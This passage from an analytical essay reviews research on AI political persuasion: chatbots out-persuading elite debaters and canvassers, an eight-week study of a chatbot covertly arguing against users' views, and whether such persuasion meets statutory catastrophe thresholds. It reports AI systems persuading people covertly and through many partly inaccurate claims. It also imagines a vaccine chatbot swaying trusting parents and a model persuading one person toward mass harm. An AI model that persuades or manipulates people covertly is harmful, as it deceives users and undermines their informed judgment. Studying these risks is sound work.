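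Stronger evidence came in July 2025 from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. British participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated it again. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, a difference of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. That works out to a shift of roughly 10 points from a conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

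By September 2025, legislators could have known that a short conversation with a chatbot changes political opinions and that part of the change lasts for weeks. The committee staff had told them about research on AI persuasion and about the covert experiment on Reddit. But nobody had shown that AI persuasion could kill dozens of people. The known deaths, such as Sewell Setzer's, each involved one user.

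SB 53 covers loss of control, even though nobody had shown that it could kill dozens of people. Legislators therefore could not consistently have rejected persuasion just because it had not yet caused a disaster. They could have argued that an escaped model could more obviously cause mass death than a persuasive one.

Weak evidence is an even poorer explanation for the later laws. On March 11, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Contrary to earlier research, the seven leading models tested were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Hochul signed New York's amended law 16 days later with California's list intact, and Illinois adopted the same list that summer. If weak evidence had been the main obstacle, someone would probably have reopened the question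 as the evidence improved.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

The most thorough comparison of AI with expert persuaders came out in June 2026, too late for any of the three legislatures to consider. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, funded the work.

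In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI model or a person who argued for that position, without knowing which. Afterward they rated the position again, and the researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

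The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

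Forty-three debaters returned for a second round after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by about 4 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

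The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

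A law against manipulation is harder to write if the model's advantage comes from giving people many reasons quickly, because there may be no trick to prohibit. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether listeners are given reasons they can inspect and reject. A model that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes is offering reasons, but few listeners can inspect them all.

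Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters. Nineteen of them took part, and they had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they moved opinions 5.9 points less than the AI did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking with an AI by about 21 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years.

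Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the researchers found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The participants in those experiments had agreed to sit through an argument, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can ignore its views on taxes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use.

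Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into that kind of conversation.

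The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly shift a country's politics through a chatbot people use for other things. It is weaker evidence about chatbots designed differently. The chatbot in the experiment waited for users to mention the policy, and many people can go weeks without discussing economic policy. The vaccine chatbot imagined earlier would raise the subject itself with parents who had come to trust it. A one-point shift could also matter in a close election if the same effect applied to votes, which the experiment did not test.

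Other writers have noticed the same gap between experiments and everyday life. Tadepalli found no evidence that AI persuasion is having much effect in the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thought AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but warned that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking.

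### Why a change of opinion is not yet a catastrophe

Even the largest of these effects would not meet the statutory definition. Suppose a model talks with ten million voters and raises their support for a tariff by 13 points. Some would change their minds again by election day. Enough of the rest would have to vote differently to change who wins, and the winners would have to pass the tariff. Even if the tariff then cost the country $5 billion in lost trade, the loss would not be property damage and would not come from a single incident.

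Persuasion about health can lead to physical harm more directly, because parents who change their minds about a vaccine can act the same week. The change of mind still has to last until a child's appointment, outweigh the doctor's advice, and affect enough families in one place for an outbreak to start. The experiments provide little evidence about those conditions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on both behavior and opinions, but signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than refusing a child's vaccination.

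Thin evidence is therefore a more convincing explanation when combined with the thresholds. By late 2025 there was good evidence that AI could change minds, but almost none that this would cause deaths on the scale SB 53 requires. A legislator could have taken the July study seriously and still thought that persuasion belonged in a different law.

Averages may be the wrong measure, however. A model could cause 51 deaths without changing public opinion. It might need to persuade only one person with access to a crowded building, or the members of a small sect. An experiment that measures the average change among thousands of paid volunteers reveals very little about the most susceptible person in a million, and no ethics board would let researchers test this by trying to persuade someone to commit mass murder.
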